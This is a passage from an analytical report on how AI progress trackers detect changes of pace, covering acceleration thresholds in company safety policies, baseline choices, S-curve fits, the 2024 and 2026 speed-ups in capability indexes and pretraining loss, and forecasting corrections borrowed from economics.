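| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Progress "substantially accelerating" because of AI | "historical rates" |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Double the rate of progress, plausibly because of automated research | The rate expected without significant contributions from AI |

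Anterola and colleagues propose progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months as a minimum that all three could accept. They reason that Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's allow the same amount of extra progress. A year at double speed yields 24 months of progress, or 12 extra months. Three months at five times the normal speed yields 15 months of progress, which is also 12 extra.

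However, the two conditions can give different warnings. A company that progressed at four times its normal speed for years would meet Anthropic's condition in the first year but never cross the fivefold threshold.

The proposal measures a company's pace as the gain in capability index score between two of its frontier models, divided by the time between their releases. For example, Anthropic reported a score of 161 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, using its own version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 about 134 days earlier, so the pace was 43.6 points a year. Anterola and colleagues use a baseline of 16.4 points a year, from two Anthropic models released in 2024 and early 2025. The ratio of the new pace to the baseline is 2.66, well below 5. Measured from Claude Opus 4.6, released 61 days before Mythos Preview, the ratio is 3.29.

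A slope drawn through two models is very sensitive to noise. If each score had a random error of 2.5 points, the first ratio would be uncertain by about 0.6 either way and the second by about 1.3. This is a good reason to require at least three months between the models. The ratio also depends on release dates, which companies control. If Anthropic had released Mythos three months later, the first ratio would have been about 1.6.

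The choice of baseline matters even more, because a baseline half as steep would have put Mythos over the threshold, at 5.3. Anterola and colleagues argue that the baseline must come from a fixed period, as it does in the Stanford lab's Takeoff Tracker. If analysts keep refitting the baseline, they may never declare a break, as the table shows for a pace that rises by half every year.

| Year | Pace (points a year) | Multiple of year 0 | Multiple of the average of all earlier years | Multiple of the previous year |
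|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | | | |
| 1 | 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 33.8 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 50.6 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

With the fixed baseline, the pace has doubled by year 2 and quintupled by year 4. With a baseline that averages all earlier years, the doubling shows up a year later, and the fivefold increase doesn't show up until year 10. With a baseline that uses only the previous year, neither increase ever shows up. A previous-year baseline can also hide the extent of a slowdown. If the pace fell by a third every year, it would always be two-thirds of the previous year's, even after it had dropped to a fifth of the original.

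No data are missing in this example, so filled gaps did not cause the error. But the error resembles trend imputation because the analyst uses a recent trend to decide what to expect.

A fixed baseline also has a drawback. If the pace doubles once and then stays steady, the ratio remains at 2 and the alarm never switches off. The ratio shows that the pace differs from an old one, but not whether it is changing now, so an analyst who wants to know both needs both baselines.

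Anthropic has changed its own baseline twice. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). By April, the baseline was the rate the company would expect without significant contributions from AI. Anthropic has to estimate that rate because nobody can observe it.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, adds a second condition for dramatic acceleration. Progress must also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions. Anthropic made the change to exclude cases in which progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI tools. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed from 10 points a year to 5, and AI keeps it at 10. The old wording would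 have counted this as a dramatic acceleration because it is double the expected rate, although progress had not sped up. Under the new wording, progress would also have to reach 20 points a year.

The new condition works like a fixed baseline only if Anthropic decides when significant AI contributions began. In the table's example, if the company decides they began after year 0, the pace to beat is 20, and progress passes it in year 2. If it decides they began after year 2, the pace to beat is 45, and progress passes it in year 4. A company that recognizes AI's contribution late would therefore raise its own threshold.

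### Jumps and S-curves

Analysts can also make the opposite mistake of announcing a lasting change of pace when there is none. Noise can cause this, as the 38% false-alarm rate shows, and so can a one-time jump in level. If a new training method lifts every later model by 5 points but leaves the pace unchanged, the next few models will all be above the old trend, and a test that measures only the distance from that trend will wrongly indicate a speed-up.

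To avoid this, the analyst can let the new line start at any height and look only at its slope. In the example with monthly releases, detecting a real doubling then takes eight months instead of five. TasteVal's test fits two separate lines, so a jump alone could produce a large F. But the 95% intervals for the doubling time before and after the break don't overlap (6.6 to 54 months before, 1.7 to 5 after), so the slope itself almost certainly changed. A fit that allowed a bend but no jump gave a similar doubling time after the break, 2.5 months.

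An S-curve is harder to rule out because its early part is nearly identical to exponential growth. Many technologies follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, and then leveling off as they approach a limit. The table compares a quantity that keeps doubling with an S-curve that has the same starting growth rate and a limit of 100.

| Doubling periods elapsed | Exponential | S-curve |
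|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 |
| 6 | 64 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 72 |

After five doublings, the S-curve is only a quarter below the exponential. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is far too wide to reveal a gap of that size.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Its midpoint, after which growth slows even on a linear axis, fell on June 6, 2025. METR had fitted a similar curve and found a midpoint far in the future.

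That comparison favors the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted it by minimizing the squared error in the time horizons themselves, while METR minimized the error in their logarithms. With their method, a 10% error on a horizon of 100 minutes counts for more than a 100% error on one of 4 minutes, so the last few models largely determine the fit. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues tested it on the data they had fitted it to.

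Their second model explains the trend by treating an AI model's time horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning, the ability that developers train by having models work through problems step by step. The midpoint of the first curve came in November 2024, and the forecasting model put the midpoint of the second in June 2026. When S-curves overlap like this, each new technology takes over as the last one levels off, and the combined curve looks exponential until no new technology arrives. The model's forecasts stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

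Later results count against both forecasts. An S-curve can't exceed twice its midpoint value. The best measured time horizon was still only about five hours in January 2026, so a midpoint in June 2025 implies a limit below ten hours. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The lower bound of that estimate was 5.3 hours, but METR's November 2026 update also showed gains on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Ge and colleagues had offered their curves as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not a firm forecast, and they are still right that a fit to past data can't show whether the next technology will arrive.

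The same reasoning applies to speed-ups. Suppose a new training method adds 10 points a year to an index's usual 10-point annual rise, and its benefits run out after 18 months. The analyst with monthly data would correctly detect the faster pace after five months, but for the next 13 months the index would not show that it was temporary. Jaffe and Sherburn raise this possibility for TasteVal. They had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted, and it found many that tuned or recombined existing methods but none that invented a new one. They warn that progress may slow if it comes to depend on new ideas. More data on the index can't show in advance whether a faster pace will continue, so the analyst also needs evidence about what is causing it and how long that cause can last.

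## Two recent changes of pace in AI and when the trackers showed them

Two recent changes can be used to test the argument that AI trackers lag when the pace of progress changes. AI models began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2026 the rate at which OpenAI's models improved at predicting text rose several-fold. Outsiders learned of these changes five months to almost two years late, but filling gaps with trends caused hardly any of the delay.

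### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI dates the speed-up in its capabilities index to April 8, 2024. Its analysts fitted two straight lines, meeting at a bend, to the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. They tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend and kept the one that left the smallest errors. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration. METR's time horizons showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

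These dates are rough. When the analysts repeated the work on resampled data, the middle 90% of the dates for the index ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the new pace was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the old one.

The April date may also be too early. The range ends on August 19, 2024, more than three weeks before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and Epoch AI links the speed-up to reasoning models. A level jump could explain the mismatch. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the record among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year, while the overall record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

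Suppose that in September 2024 the record jumped by 3.4 points and its pace rose from 6 to 14 points a year. The new trend line, extended backward, would meet the old one about five months earlier, in April, because the two lines separate by 8 points a year. A fit that allows a bend but no jump will therefore tend to date the change to spring, even if nothing happened until September.

### When the speed-up became visible

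METR published its first time horizons in March 2025. It estimated that they had been doubling about every seven months, but noted that they might have been doubling faster in 2024, every three to five months. The faster figure was based on only six models. METR reported this possible change five months after October 2024 and eleven months after April 2024.

Neither tracker existed during those months, so neither could have been slow to show the changes. Ho and colleagues published the method behind Epoch AI's index only in 2025, and METR noted the possible speed-up when it first published its chart.

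Even with the index, an analyst would have had to wait to detect the change. Epoch AI estimates that the new trend rose 7.1 points a year faster than the old one. When o1-preview came out in September 2024, the gap between the trends was only 3 points, and the confidence interval for the model's score ran from 129.7 to 139.7. When the full o1 followed in December, the gap had grown to 5 points and the interval for its score was only 4 points wide. Late 2024 is therefore about the earliest anyone could have identified the change with some confidence, three months before METR's warning.

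Firmer findings took much longer. Epoch AI's analysis includes Gemini 3 Flash, which Google released on December 17, 2025, so the analysts finished it at least 20 months after the date they gave for the bend. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the group updated its time horizons on January 29, 2026. The updated horizons had doubled about every four months since 2024, and about every three months among models from 2025 alone. Much of this wait was avoidable, because the gap between the old and new trends in Epoch AI's index had reached 7 points by April 2025, when nobody had yet built the index.

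The speed-up in time horizons could in principle be an artefact of the uneven scale that Nguyen and Fithian found, on which horizons rise easily from 2 to 30 minutes. An artefact of this kind would produce fast growth up to 30 minutes and slower growth afterwards. METR's figures, as Epoch AI lists them, show the opposite:

| Period | Time horizon at start and end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to October 2024 | 5.4 to 29.6 minutes | 8 months |
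| October 2024 to November 2025 | 29.6 to 289 minutes | 4 months |

Models crossed the easy range slowly and the hard range quickly, so the real speed-up was probably larger than it looks on the chart. The last value is for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval of 109 to 1,225 minutes. If the second period ends instead with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was released five days earlier and has a horizon of 162 minutes, the doubling time is about five months, still faster than before.

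### Eight curves and four ways to prepare the data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 16, 2026) tested the 2024 speed-up more rigorously by fitting eight curves to each of four measures: the capabilities index, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML's machine-learning problems. One curve was a straight line, one was a line with at most one bend, and one used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five steepened gradually, including one that reaches infinity at a finite date.

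To compare the curves, the analysts fitted each one to the data up to some date, measured how well it predicted the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process. This penalizes curves that fit past data well but predict poorly.

The evidence for an acceleration was strong on three of the four measures. The best predictor across those three was the pair of separate lines, which showed a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by progress two to three times as fast. Several steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not say exactly how fast progress had become.

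WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions developers had not been training them for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to show a modest break in the trend. The three measures that did speed up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so other skills may not have sped up as much.

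Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways:

- Only models that set a new record, each on its release date.
- The main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.
- A value for every day, carrying the latest record forward until the next one.
- A value for every day, with a straight line drawn between one record and the next.

The last method keeps a burst of frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The high-level conclusions were the same with all four.

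That result is reassuring about history, but it is weak evidence of how the methods would have performed at the time. Nearly all the days that Epoch AI filled lie between two known records, and the change of pace shows in those records. On December 1, 2024, however, an analyst's latest record would have been o1-mini's score from September 12. Carry-forward would have shown eleven weeks without progress, and interpolation would have been impossible without a later record. On December 17, OpenAI released o1, which raised the record by 6 points. Interpolation now spreads those 6 points evenly over the autumn, so the chart shows steady progress in weeks when nobody could have seen any.

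The scores have changed as well. In Epoch AI's data from December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had 152.0 points and Google's slightly older Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0, so GPT-5.2 set no record. In a version that runs to August 2026, GPT-5.2 is ahead, with 153.3 points to Gemini 3 Pro's 153.1. A test on the later version therefore uses a ranking that was not in the earlier data.

The six-month prediction test is closer to real conditions because each curve is fitted only to releases up to a given date. But it compares the curves' average accuracy over the whole period, so it doesn't show when the winning curve began to beat the straight line. That curve also treats reasoning models as a separate category, and the reason to do so was far from obvious when there were only two or three of them.

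### Forecasts that followed the old trend

People who extend a trend by eye can lag even when the tracker does not. In January 2026, for example, Cotra forecast that the best time horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. The table shows what different past rates would have predicted from the same starting point.

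| Past rate | Doubling time | Time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original long-run trend | 7 months | 16 hours |
| Cotra's median forecast | 5.3 months | 24 hours |
| Trend since 2024 | 4 months | 40 hours |
| Trend among 2025 models | 3 months | 80 hours |

The pace since 2024 was therefore at the optimistic edge of her range. She had based that range on average growth since 2019, a period mostly before the speed-up. At the pace of her median forecast, models would have reached a 12-hour horizon in late July, but METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, already had one.

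Cotra does not take the 12 hours literally. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in METR's human completion times as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a four-month doubling time, that equals about five months of progress, so the estimate for one model cannot prove that her forecast was wrong. However, METR's later measurements and her revised guess of more than 100 hours also suggest that it was.

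Extrapolating a trend works well while the trend holds. Epoch AI found that forecasters had predicted most benchmark results for 2025 fairly well. Epoch's own index showed no change of pace that year, and its record kept rising by about 14 points a year.

### OpenAI's loss figures

The 2026 change appeared in pretraining loss, which no public tracker followed. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, developers reward it for succeeding at tasks. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

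Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how loss is calculated. Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 90% gives 0.11. The loss for a text, which researchers also call log-perplexity, is the average loss over all its tokens.

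On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI had measured 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own software. Pachocki wrote that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Two days later, METR published its analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Cotra and Denain fitted two lines to the losses, leaving out a model that OpenAI had not released. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the speedup at between 4 and 10 times.

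The public first heard of the change nine months after it happened because OpenAI kept its numbers secret, though the models were on sale the whole time.

The exact ratio is open to doubt. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Suppose a passage has a total loss of 90 and is divided into 100 tokens under the old system and 95 under the new one. The average loss per token rises from 0.90 to about 0.95, although the prediction is equally good. If uncorrected, the change would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, make the years before 2026 look too flat, and so exaggerate the break. It could not create a break in February 2026, because the switch came almost two years earlier.

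Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. A test set of OpenAI's own code could also favour models that had seen more code in training. Raschka names the share of code in the training mix among the unglamorous choices behind such gains.

### Why the capability indexes show no matching break

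Neither Epoch AI's index nor MCI, the capability index in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, changes pace at the beginning of 2026. This is puzzling if OpenAI's models suddenly became much better at prediction, since we would expect their test scores to climb faster too. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes the explanation proposed by METR's researchers.

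The table shows why loss and capability can diverge. Both columns come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report. The scores are from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index.

| OpenAI model | Release | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
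| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points in eleven months while the loss hardly changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.141, but the score rose more slowly, by 27 points in 19 months. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

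In a December 5 note, Kinniment and two colleagues at METR propose that models differ in how well they predict each token and how well they use many tokens of working to solve a problem. Both indexes let models use plenty of working, so either kind of progress raises the scores. An index might rise by 14 points in one year, with 13 points from better use of working and 1 from better prediction. If each contributes 7 points the next year, the index still rises by 14, even though prediction's contribution has grown sevenfold. The researchers offer the idea only as a possible explanation, and METR describes such notes as less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports.

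Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), reaches a similar view from its own data. It calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from June 2024 to February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. Seeing both changes of pace would have required tracking both measures, since loss alone would not have shown the speed-up of 2024 and the indexes alone would not have shown the break of 2026.

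Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text, so their values aren't comparable, but rates of change within Anthropic's series are. The table uses the values that 机器之心 lists.

| Period | Loss at start and end | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 (March 2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 0.313 to 0.279 | 0.018 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.279 to 0.250 | 0.025 |
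| Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 0.250 to 0.237 | 0.022 |
| Mythos Preview to an unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.250 to 0.225 | 0.043 |

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. In one place, 机器之心 gives the release date as September, which would raise the rate for that model to 0.031 a year. Anthropic's released models show no clear break in 2026 with either date, and the fastest fall appears only when unreleased models are included. According to Techkoll, METR's updated analysis finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

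Another possible explanation is that the steep fall made up for those flat years. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem, so the results of two years of ordinary research arrived at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model with the internal name Spud, from around March 2026, in much the same way. If this explanation is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly again. From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.143 in two and a half years, or 0.057 a year. If research progressed steadily throughout, its true pace was about 2.6 times the rate at which the loss fell before February 2026 and about a third of the rate after it.

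gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, not an established fact. OpenAI's unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732, lower again than GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, which fits both a lasting inflection and a catch-up that has not finished. Several more models should tell them apart.

Trackers of training compute would not have shown the break either. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains, so a training run's total compute is a much weaker guide to a model's ability than its loss is. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind its models, and that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations.

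Inferring compute from benchmark scores would produce this kind of overestimate when training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI's data on time horizons include several compute figures inferred this way, such as those for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. If outsiders did the same for the newest Claude models, then gap-filling did mislead them in 2026, but the method that failed was cross-sectional imputation, which relied on an outdated relationship between scores and compute.

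### Anthropic's faster pace since October 2025

METR reported another change of pace on November 5, 2026, after studying Anthropic with privileged access. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR also cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted has several plausible interpretations.

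The finding came thirteen months after the change began. Epoch AI's public scores show how hard it would have been to see the change sooner. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by 13.3 points a year. The table compares later Claude models' scores with an extension of that trend.

| Model | Release | Score | Old trend | Difference |
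|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 150 | 149 | +1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 155 | 152 | +3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | 156 | 154 | +2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 158 | 156 | +2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | 162 | 156 | +6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24, 2026 | 162 | 158 | +4 |

The 90% intervals for these scores are between 3 and 6 points wide. An analyst who announced a speed-up in February would have doubted it in April and May and felt vindicated in June. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic scored at 161 in April on its own version of the index, would have supported the claim, but it does not appear in Epoch AI's list.

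Fable 5 might also be a level jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models, on which the recent trend rises by 29 points a year. In its assessment, METR rejects the idea that the data show only a jump. But dprkay finds that the data fit quite well with a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, plus a pace 1.63 times the old one. Both readings include a speed-up but differ on its size.

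nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of posts that began that year, recently offered an account that links this change to the speed-up of 2024. On that account, each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, and at different dates. OpenAI did so in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. What looked like an industry-wide acceleration in 2024 was mostly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's may be the same switch to large-scale reinforcement learning, made a year later. Epoch AI's scores broadly agree with those dates.

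| Company | Models | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 – May 2024 | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini to GPT-5.2 Pro | September 2024 – December 2025 | 15 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | July 2023 – June 2024 | 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | June 2024 – September 2025 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | September 2025 – June 2026 | 22 |

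The rates for 2023 are the least reliable because the intervals for the earliest scores are about 10 points wide. Still, Anthropic's rate jumped in late 2025 but not in 2024.

If nostalgebraist is right, METR's finding is weaker evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development, because a similar speed-up at OpenAI happened earlier, when AI agents were too weak to help much. That explanation is still possible, since the two companies could have sped up for different reasons.

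Some of the lag has nothing to do with missing data. An index of the best score from any company shows a speed-up at one company only when that company takes the lead. From December 2025 to April 2026, OpenAI set every new record on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's first record after its speed-up came with Fable 5 in June 2026, eight months after METR's date for the change. Until then, the industry's record kept rising in a straight line, and a separate line for each company would have shown more.

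### How much of the delay came from filled gaps

The table gives the date of each change, the date of the first published finding and the main cause of the delay.

| Change of pace | Date of change | Published | Delay | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | October 2024 | March 2025, as a possibility | 5 months | No tracker yet, then too few models |
| Epoch AI's index | April 2024, or September if it was a jump | December 2025 at the earliest | 15 to 20 months | No tracker until 2025, then noise |
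| OpenAI's loss | February 2026 | November 22, 2026 | 9 months | OpenAI kept the figures private |
| Anthropic's index scores | October 2025 | November 5, 2026 | 13 months | Noise, private models and other companies' records |

Filling gaps with trends explains essentially none of these delays. Epoch AI's index and METR's chart contain no values filled in this way, and nobody published a series for OpenAI's loss that could have contained any.

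If a tracker had known OpenAI's loss up to February 2026 and then used trend imputation, it would have assumed that the loss kept falling by 0.022 a year. The loss actually fell 0.134 a year faster than that, so by November, nine months later, the tracker's estimate would have been 0.10 too high. That error equals about four and a half years of progress at the old pace. But no method would have revealed the break before OpenAI published. Leaving the series blank would not have done so, and neither would cross-sectional imputation from the capability indexes, which showed no change of pace.

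The old trend led people to expect slower progress than occurred. Cotra's median forecast implied a 12-hour time horizon in late July 2026, but METR's estimate for a model released in February put that milestone at least five months earlier. A forecast based only on the growth since 2024 would have put it at about the start of June, still nearly four months late.

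## Proposed corrections and what each would cost

Better ways of filling gaps would hardly have shortened the delays of 2024 and 2026. Some of the proposed corrections deal with filled values, while others try to get real measurements sooner. Several have a long record in economics, but none has a record with AI trackers.

### Marking estimates and keeping old versions

The easiest correction is disclosure. A tracker can mark every imputed value, report what share of its values are imputed, and keep every published version of its data. Statistical agencies already do much of this. BEA, for example, listed the figures it had assumed for December 2008.

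If a tracker discloses how much of its index is imputed and at what pace, readers can work out the pace of the measured series on the day of publication. In the ten-series example, the published pace is 14 points a year when the true pace is 20. Suppose the tracker states that 60% of the index is imputed at the old pace of 10. The imputed values then contribute 6 of the 14 points, and the four measured series contribute the other 8. Those four have 40% of the weight, so they must be growing at 8 / 0.4 = 20 points a year.

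The tracker should also publish how much of the index's growth comes from filled values. This can differ a lot from the imputed share, as it did in the payroll figures. In this example, filled values account for 6 of the 14 points of growth, or 43%.

Readers can check whether an indicator lags if the tracker keeps old versions of its data instead of overwriting them. If it revises every first figure upward by 3 points, for example, that suggests the rate it uses to fill gaps is out of date. Keeping old versions is as important for Epoch AI's index as for any economic series. But a run of revisions is weak evidence on its own, as the payroll figures showed.

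Disclosing how much of an index is estimated takes staff time and may reduce its prestige, since an index labeled 60% estimated looks less authoritative. Disclosure also doesn't make any data arrive sooner.

### Filling gaps with current data

A tracker can also fill gaps using current data instead of the old trend. In the ten-series example, it would assume that the six late series are growing at the same pace as the four it has measured. If all ten sped up from 10 to 20 points a year, the index would show 20 with no lag from filling. If only the four measured series sped up, the index would still show 20, although the true pace would be 14.

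The table adds a compromise that fills the late series halfway between the old trend and the current pace of the measured series. It also adds the case where only the late series sped up.

| Series that sped up | True pace | Filled with old trend | Filled with current pace | Filled halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 | 14 | 20 | 17 |
| Only the four measured | 14 | 14 | 20 | 17 |
| Only the six late | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

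In the first two rows, the old trend is wrong by 6 points in one case and the current pace is wrong by 6 points in the other. If these cases are equally likely, the halfway method has the lowest average squared error because it is wrong by 3 points in both. A nowcasting model makes a similar compromise, with weights based on past data.

None of the methods helps in the third case, which may be the most relevant one for AI. The measured series would be public models, and the late series would be models that companies keep private. The 2026 break in OpenAI's pretraining loss was an example.

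BLS's payroll forecast and Epoch AI's index now both work partly this way, and the early results for the BLS forecast are good. The drawbacks are more noise in ordinary times and false alarms when the measured series poorly predict the rest.

### Methods that adapt after a break

Many economic models assume that a series returns to a long-run normal level. When that level changes, these models keep pulling their forecasts back to the old one. Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, cite models of British wages and prices fitted to data up to 1979, when Margaret Thatcher came to power. The models that assumed a long-run level forecast the 1980s badly, while one that used only changes from one period to the next did reasonably well.

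Clements and Hendry also studied a simpler repair called intercept correction, in which the forecaster adds the model's latest error to every later forecast. They showed that this removes the bias if the model's constant term has changed once, before the forecast starts.

For example, suppose an index's growth rate averages 10 points a year and moves halfway back to that average each quarter after a surprise. The model is then:

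next quarter's rate = 5 + half of this quarter's rate

Now the constant rises from 5 to 10, which raises the average rate to 20. In the first quarter after the change, the rate is 10 + 5 = 15. The model had predicted 10, so its error is +5, and the forecaster adds 5 to each forecast from then on. The table compares the forecasts with the outcomes if the pace really changed and if the error was a fluke.

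| Quarters ahead | Rate if the pace changed | Rate if it was a fluke | Forecast without correction | Forecast with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 18.8 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 19.4 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 19.4 |

The correction removes the error caused by a real change, but it also carries the latest random error into the next forecast, so a fluke makes that forecast worse. If the random errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the typical error one quarter ahead without correction is 2 points when nothing has changed and 5.4 points when the constant has risen by 5. With correction, it is 2.8 points in both cases. Correcting therefore reduces the typical error if the change is larger than one standard deviation of the noise.

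A forecaster can reduce the added noise by averaging several recent errors, but the correction then takes longer to work. A correction based on a four-quarter average would add only about 1.25 of the needed 5 points in the first quarter after the change.

Intercept correction works less well on an index that follows a trend line. Suppose an index at 100 was rising 10 points a year and doubles its pace. After six months it is at 110, which is 5 points above the old line. Intercept correction adds those 5 points to the old line and forecasts 115 at the end of the year, but the index will be at 120. The correction fixes the level but not the pace, so a forecaster who wants to catch a change of pace has to apply it to the growth rate.

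It also needs at least one observation from after the change. Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, tried to avoid this requirement for the US inflation surge of 2021. Prices rose at an annualized average of 6.93% that year, while a simple model fitted to the full history up to December 2020 predicted about 3.5%. Adding the errors the model had made in 1978 and 1979, during an earlier surge, raised the forecast to 6.83%. Related methods, such as fitting the model only to data from 1973 to 1980, also closed most of the gap, and the gains extended to eight other price indexes.

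This method only works if the forecaster chooses the right episode. Stevanović argues that by December 2020, strained supply chains, rising commodity prices and loose monetary policy already pointed to the 1970s as the episode to use. That is easier to see in hindsight, and a forecaster who made the same adjustment in a calm year would have overpredicted inflation by more than 3 points. AI forecasters also have far fewer past episodes to borrow from.

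Other methods rely on recent data. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, describes re-estimating a model on a shorter period and modeling changes instead of levels, and notes that the second approach increases the variance of the errors. *SynForecast* (2026) compared three forecasting methods on simulated monthly series with a single large shift. A neural network that used only the last 18 months was barely affected by older shifts but did badly when the shift fell within those months. A smoothing method that used the whole history lost a little accuracy when the shift was at least six months old, and did far better than the neural network when it was exactly six months old.

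No method works best in every case. *Robust Forecast Methods and Monitoring during Structural Change* tested several on simulated data and on many British and American economic series. Monitoring for a break and then adjusting the model brought only small improvements over methods that always give recent data more weight. According to *postshock* (2026), which summarizes earlier research, the results also depend on how far ahead the forecast is, how much data there is and when the shift happened.

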